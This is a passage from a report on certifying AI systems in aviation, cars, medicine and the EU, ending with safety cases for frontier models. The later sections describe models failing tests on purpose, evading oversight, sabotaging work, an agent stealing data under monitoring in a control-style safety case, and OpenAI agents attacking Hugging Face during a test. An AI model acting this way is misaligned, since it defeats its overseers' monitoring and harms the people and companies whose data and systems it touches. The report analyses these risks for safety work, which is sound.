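For the higher levels, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the industry have developed a process called learning assurance, which applies to data and training the discipline that DO-178C applies to code. EASA draws it as a W rather than a V, because the developer verifies the model once after training and again after installing it on the aircraft's hardware. Cofer outlines the industry version in four steps, which for the runway network could look like this:

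1. Engineers define the operational design domain, for example daylight, at least five kilometres of visibility and a normal approach angle. They collect data and show that the data are complete (every relevant condition appears) and representative (conditions appear in realistic proportions). Then they train the network until it reaches a performance target.
2. They verify the trained model for generalization, stability and robustness.
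3. They write the program that will run the model on the aircraft, using conventional methods.
4. They show that the installed version still has the properties of the trained one. If the aircraft's computer stores parameters in eight bits instead of 32, for example, rounding could change some answers.

The second step serves the same purpose as structural coverage in conventional software. Generalization means good performance on new inputs within the domain. Stability is what verification researchers call local robustness. In Cofer's outline, robustness means sensible behaviour near the edge of the domain, such as at exactly five kilometres of visibility.

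Verifiers can supply some of this evidence for small networks. Cofer and two co-authors used Marabou on a collision avoidance network from Boeing. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which was unintended. A certifier would want to know about that case before approval but would not have seen it in a good average score.

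For networks with very few inputs, engineers can also combine dense testing with a proven limit on how quickly the output can change. Suppose a network estimates the fuel in a tank from one sensor with a range of 0 to 10 volts. Engineers test it every 0.01 volts, which takes 1,001 tests, and prove that its estimate never changes by more than 200 litres per volt. Every possible reading is within 0.005 volts of a tested one, so its estimate can differ from the estimate at the nearest tested reading by at most 200 × 0.005 = 1 litre. With three sensors, the same spacing requires about a billion tests, which take less than three hours at 100,000 tests per second. With ten sensors, it requires about 10³⁰ tests, which is too many to run.

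For this reason Cofer expected that simple networks could be certified even at level A, but that networks that process images would not yet qualify. The industry committee decided to be more cautious.

### The joint standard and its limits

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards in the United States and Europe, are developing the new standard together, as ARP6983 and ED-324 respectively. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation to the FAA based on the seventh draft, says the first issue covers only supervised learning (training on labelled examples) that ends before the model enters service. The first issue excludes models that keep learning in flight, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for its actions), and any function above level C.

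The committee says the cap protects against the uncertainties of a new technology. The cap also roughly matches what testing can establish. Authorities don't convert software levels into failure rates, but for a whole system they allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours. Under the 3/p rule, testing to that limit requires 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 simulators could complete in 125 days. Testing to the limit for catastrophic failures would require 3 billion hours.

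However, the cap excludes a network from levels A and B even if a verifier has proved all its required properties, while allowing a large image network at level C on statistical evidence. A rule that also depended on how thoroughly engineers can analyse a network would fit the technical evidence better, but it would be harder for a certifier to apply.

Requirements also change meaning under the new standard, because the committee's approach defines acceptable behaviour by performance thresholds and accepted errors. If the runway network must find the runway in 99% of test pictures, a version that misses nine in 1,000 meets its requirement. Safety then depends on what the rest of the aircraft does in those nine cases, so the certifier needs evidence about the whole system, including any run-time assurance.

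EUROCAE once aimed to publish the standard by the end of 2025. By August of that year, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and had moved the target to June 2026. That month, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from outside the organisation. A more recent EUROCAE work list gives June 2027 as the target for supporting information and for a study of what the standard would need in order to cover reinforcement learning.

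### EASA, the FAA and what may fly

EASA's guidance covers a wider range of AI than the joint standard does. EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels of AI according to what is left for people to do:

- At level 0, the AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision.
- At level 1, it assists a person.
- At level 2, it decides or acts under human oversight.
- At level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

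The agency's March 2024 guidance covered levels 1 and 2. In June 2026 the agency published a draft (EASA, 2026) that adds level 3 and also covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts. It took comments on the draft until August 12.

The guidance is not yet regulation, but in November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA was responding to the EU's AI Act, which applies to aircraft only through aviation law. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

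EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants what the system must not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions, and how the operator will notice if performance declines. It also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, because the person needs a realistic role in an emergency. Under its approach to software tools, a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies everything it produces, which is the same logic as proof checking. A language model that writes proofs for a separate checker could benefit from this rule, but one that summarises maintenance records for a busy engineer probably could not.

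The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates learned AI, whose parameters stay fixed in service, from learning AI, whose parameters keep changing. The agency plans to begin with low-risk uses and rely on industry standards. In July 2026, Military + Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reported that the FAA and EASA were still developing guidance, and that AI supported many airline operations but only by helping people make decisions. The magazine expected manufacturers to seek approval first for narrow functions that they can verify thoroughly.

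AI can also enter aviation through air traffic control, which the FAA both regulates and operates. Johnsson (2026) reports in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool* that the House transportation committee wants the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review how the FAA assessed the tool's risks. An agency that assesses its own system lacks the independence that certification normally provides.

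### Cars, factories and medical devices

Other industries have published more than aviation, partly because many of their documents are voluntary or set no pass/fail limits for products.

| Document | Scope | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in a car's electronics and software | Hazard analysis, failure rates of parts, records of the development process | Second edition 2018, third in preparation |
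| ISO 21448 | Hazards in a car that works as designed | Scenarios that could cause harm, and tests showing that the remaining risk is acceptable | Published 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in cars | Safety requirements for the AI and its data, and an argument that it meets them | Published 2024, as a forerunner to a full standard |
| UL 4600 | Driverless vehicles and similar products | A safety case, independent assessment, and measurements in operation | Third edition 2023 |
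| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions in any industry | None, because it is a report without requirements | Published 2024, with TS 22440 planned as its successor |
| FDA change control plans | Planned updates to AI in medical devices | A list of changes, a protocol for making them, and an assessment of their effects | Final guidance December 2024 |

The car standards divide hazards by cause. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken camera cable. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun making the network miss a cyclist. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for developers on the network itself. In the United States, no agency approves a car before it goes on sale, so manufacturers mostly choose whether to follow these standards. In Europe, an authority has to approve each type of car.

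ISO 26262 rates each hazard by severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and how hard it is for the driver to control (1 to 3). Ratings that add up to 7 give the lowest safety level, A, and ratings that add up to 10 give the highest, D. Suppose a failure could kill someone (3) in a common situation (4), but nearly every driver could brake in time (1). The total is 8, which means level B. In a car without a driver, the control rating becomes 3, so the total rises to 10 and the same failure is at level D. Removing the driver therefore raises the requirements for many unchanged components.

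UL 4600 is a goal-based standard. It requires the developer to write a safety case and lists topics that the argument must address, rather than prescribing a process. This makes it easy to apply to a new kind of network, but two developers can conform to it with very different evidence.

IEC 61508, the general standard on which ISO 26262 and many other industrial standards are based, recommends against using AI to correct faults at the upper three of its four safety integrity levels. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 is less restrictive and sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop class I under existing safety standards. Class II requires additional methods, which can be identified, and for class III no known set of methods is sufficient. A small network with a complete proof could be in class I or II, but a language model that makes safety decisions on its own would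 be hard to place in any class but III. ISO and IEC have been drafting TS 22440 to turn the report's guidance into requirements.

Medical regulators have gone furthest in approving learned models. By mid-2025, the US Food and Drug Administration listed more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, most of them for analysing images. Retraining a device's model would often require a new application, so the agency accepts change control plans. In these, the manufacturer describes in advance which changes it intends to make, how it will collect data and retrain, what tests the new version must pass, and what it will do if a version fails. For example, if a plan allows retraining on images from new scanners provided that the model still detects at least 92% of tumours, the manufacturer could release a version that detects 93% without asking again. It would need a new approval to detect a different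 disease.

A plan like this limits the kinds of change, but repeated testing can weaken it. Suppose a version that is too poor has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer tries 20 such versions with independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If it reuses the same test pictures, it may also select a version that happens to do well on them. A good protocol therefore limits the number of attempts and keeps some test data unused.

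### The EU's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act requires similar evidence for uses it classes as high-risk. After a postponement in 2026, the requirements apply from December 2, 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, and from August 2, 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and toys.

Developers will have to manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For most of the listed uses, developers assess their own systems. For products, they follow the assessment procedure that already applies to the product, which may involve an independent body.

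The Act does not set a numerical threshold for appropriate accuracy. European standards bodies are supposed to fill such gaps with harmonised standards, and a developer who follows them can presume that the system complies with the corresponding duties. The standards were due in 2025 but were delayed. A draft on quality management reached public comment in October 2025, when the standards bodies aimed to finish the main set by the end of 2026. Without these standards, each developer has to defend its own interpretation of the law, which turns a process-based duty into something close to a goal-based one.

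### A safety case for the dose-reading model

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain has long used safety cases for nuclear plants, and it extended them to offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case contains claims, which are statements that can be true or false, evidence, which is what someone measured or proved, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claims.

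For the hospital that uses a language model to fill in medication orders, the main claim could be that at most one order in a million reaches a patient with a harmful misreading. As before, the figures are invented. Four smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes at most one harmful misreading in 10,000 orders | 30,000 randomly chosen past orders without one | Many notes come from the same templates |
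| The pharmacist catches at least 99% of harmful misreadings | 300 planted errors, all caught | The model's own errors may be harder to notice |
| The model in use is the one the hospital tested | A contract that fixes the version, and a daily run on 100 standard notes | The supplier could change something that these notes don't reveal |
| Current notes resemble the tested ones | Weekly samples, and a new test when a drug or template changes | The mix could change between samples |

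The argument is that the first two limits multiply to one in a million. The claims about the model version and the notes are included because the first two limits might otherwise hold on the day of the test but not a month later.

The evidence about the pharmacist is the weakest part of the safety case. The 300 planted errors support the 99% figure only if they are as hard to spot as the model's real errors and the pharmacist is as alert on a normal day as during the test. The hospital can't easily check this with real errors. At 2,000 orders a day, a model that just meets its error limit makes one harmful misreading every five days, so collecting 300 would take over four years. The hospital could improve the evidence by planting misreadings that earlier or smaller versions of the model made, without telling the pharmacist when.

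Although none of this makes the model safer, a reviewer can see from the table that money should go first to the planted errors, because another 30,000 test orders would not strengthen the second claim.

### Models without a single use

The hospital's safety case works because the hospital knows who writes the notes, who reads the output and what counts as harm. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know these things, because people may use the same model to write poems, repair software or operate a company's computers. There is therefore no operational design domain and no single failure rate to certify. Developers have responded by narrowing the claim in a safety case to one kind of severe harm and one way of using the model.

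The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has published several templates for such arguments. One, from 2024, is for arguing that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks. It starts with a list of ways the model could cause harm, such as enabling beginners to carry out attacks that now require experts. For each one, evaluators choose test tasks that any model with the dangerous ability should be able to do. If the model fails them, it presumably lacks the ability.

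This reasoning is valid only if the tasks are easier than causing the harm and the testers got the model's best performance. A model might do better with different tools or instructions, or might fail on purpose. In 2025, Google DeepMind addressed the last possibility with five tests of whether a model can evade oversight and 11 of whether it understands its own situation. It argued that a model that does poorly on these tests can't cause severe harm by deceiving its developers. Such arguments stop working as models improve, because they depend on the model doing poorly.

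AISI and several co-authors therefore also sketched a safety case that doesn't depend on the model being weak or well-intentioned. In their example, an AI agent working inside a company might try to steal data. A red team, which plays the attacker, adapts the agent to steal as effectively as possible, while the company uses its monitoring to try to stop the theft. The safety case must show that the red team brought out the agent's full ability to steal data, that the monitoring will work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that the estimate of the remaining risk is cautious. This approach resembles run-time assurance, except that the agent may adapt to the monitor.

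In 2025, Anthropic published an argument of this general type about the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage its work, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but disagreed with parts of the argument. A safety case review should work roughly this way, but METR had no power to refuse approval.

### Safety cases for training runs

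Certifiers normally examine a finished product, which can be too late for the most advanced models because an agent can cause harm while it is still in training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

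The documentation would cover how training avoids rewarding bad behaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors the model's actions. 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. After the training team writes its argument, a member of another team looks for holes in it, writes a dissenting report, and separately estimates the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. The company must also have a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new discovery, such as a security hole, undermines the argument.

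These controls are stronger than a promise to test carefully because they specify who can stop a run and what stops it automatically. But every reviewer with a veto works for the company, and the proposal sets no limit on acceptable risk. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by the public. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi considered the plan a large improvement if OpenAI fully implements it, but was unsure it would be enough.

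OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November 18 the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to the public. The Hugging Face attack in July would have invalidated a safety case based mainly on a secure sandbox, and OpenAI concluded from the attack that it can't rely on containment alone.

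Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

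The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about monitors, because finding no attempts in the records is good evidence only if the monitors would have detected any.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but it can ask for confidential evidence to be left out, and readers then have to take more on trust. thezvi also argues that the arrangement falls short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

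Illinois law requires independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. An auditor can readily check whether a developer followed its own written procedures, such as writing the dissenting report before continuing training. It is much harder to judge whether the developer reached the right conclusion about the model, because no accepted standard defines what evidence is enough. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI has called for international standards that define high-quality evidence. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. Standards that companies write for themselves would need outside scrutiny, although the aviation industry also largely writes its own standards.

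### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson of MIT published the best-known criticism of safety cases in 2011. She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that supports this and overlook the rest. She wanted engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe, and to start early enough to change the design, because a safety case written after the system is finished mostly justifies decisions already made.

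The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently completed the aircraft's safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found the safety case full of errors and said that careful work would have exposed the danger. BAE had left over 40% of the hazards open and about another 30% unclassified. Everyone involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years. Haddon-Cave still recommended keeping safety cases, but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases".

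Supporters of safety cases usually answer that someone independent should challenge each case. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which approved the work without checking it properly, so a reviewer also needs time, access and a reason to find faults. OpenAI's dissenting report gives its writer a reason to find faults, but the writer is an employee. In autumn 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety-case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the dismissals have made colleagues afraid to speak. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports the company's reply that the researchers had broken rules on sensitive information and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. Whichever account is right, a dissenting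 report is of little use if its writer fears for their job.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he left, makes a point similar to Haddon-Cave's. He blames the culture of AI companies rather than a missing rule, and wants them to work more like nuclear plants and airports (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*).

Another answer to Leveson is to record doubts in the safety case. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby use the term "defeater" for a reason why a claim might be false. The writer lists the defeaters beside each claim and says which have been removed by further evidence, which remain, and why the remaining ones are acceptable. The last column of the hospital's table is a first step towards this. The list helps only if it is honest, but a reviewer can notice a missing doubt more easily in a list than in a 200-page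 argument that the system is safe.

Some engineers also put numbers on their confidence. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed ways of calculating confidence in a whole argument and showed that they can give implausible results. A simpler calculation, similar to one that Peter Bishop and co-authors published in 2011, only asks how bad things could be if a claim is false. Let x be the probability that it is false, y the failure probability if it is true, and w the worst failure probability if it is false. Then the overall failure probability is at most

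(1 − x)y + xw.

Suppose the hospital's reviewers accept every claim except the one about the pharmacist, of which they are 95% sure. If that claim is true, y is one in a million. If it is false, the pharmacist might catch nothing, so w is the model's own rate of one in 10,000. The limit is then 0.95 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁴, or about six in a million, which is six times the hospital's target. At 99% confidence, it is still about two in a million. The hospital could meet its target despite the 5% doubt if the model made at most one harmful misreading in 100,000 orders. To support that claim, the hospital would need 300,000 test orders without a harmful misreading instead of 30,000.
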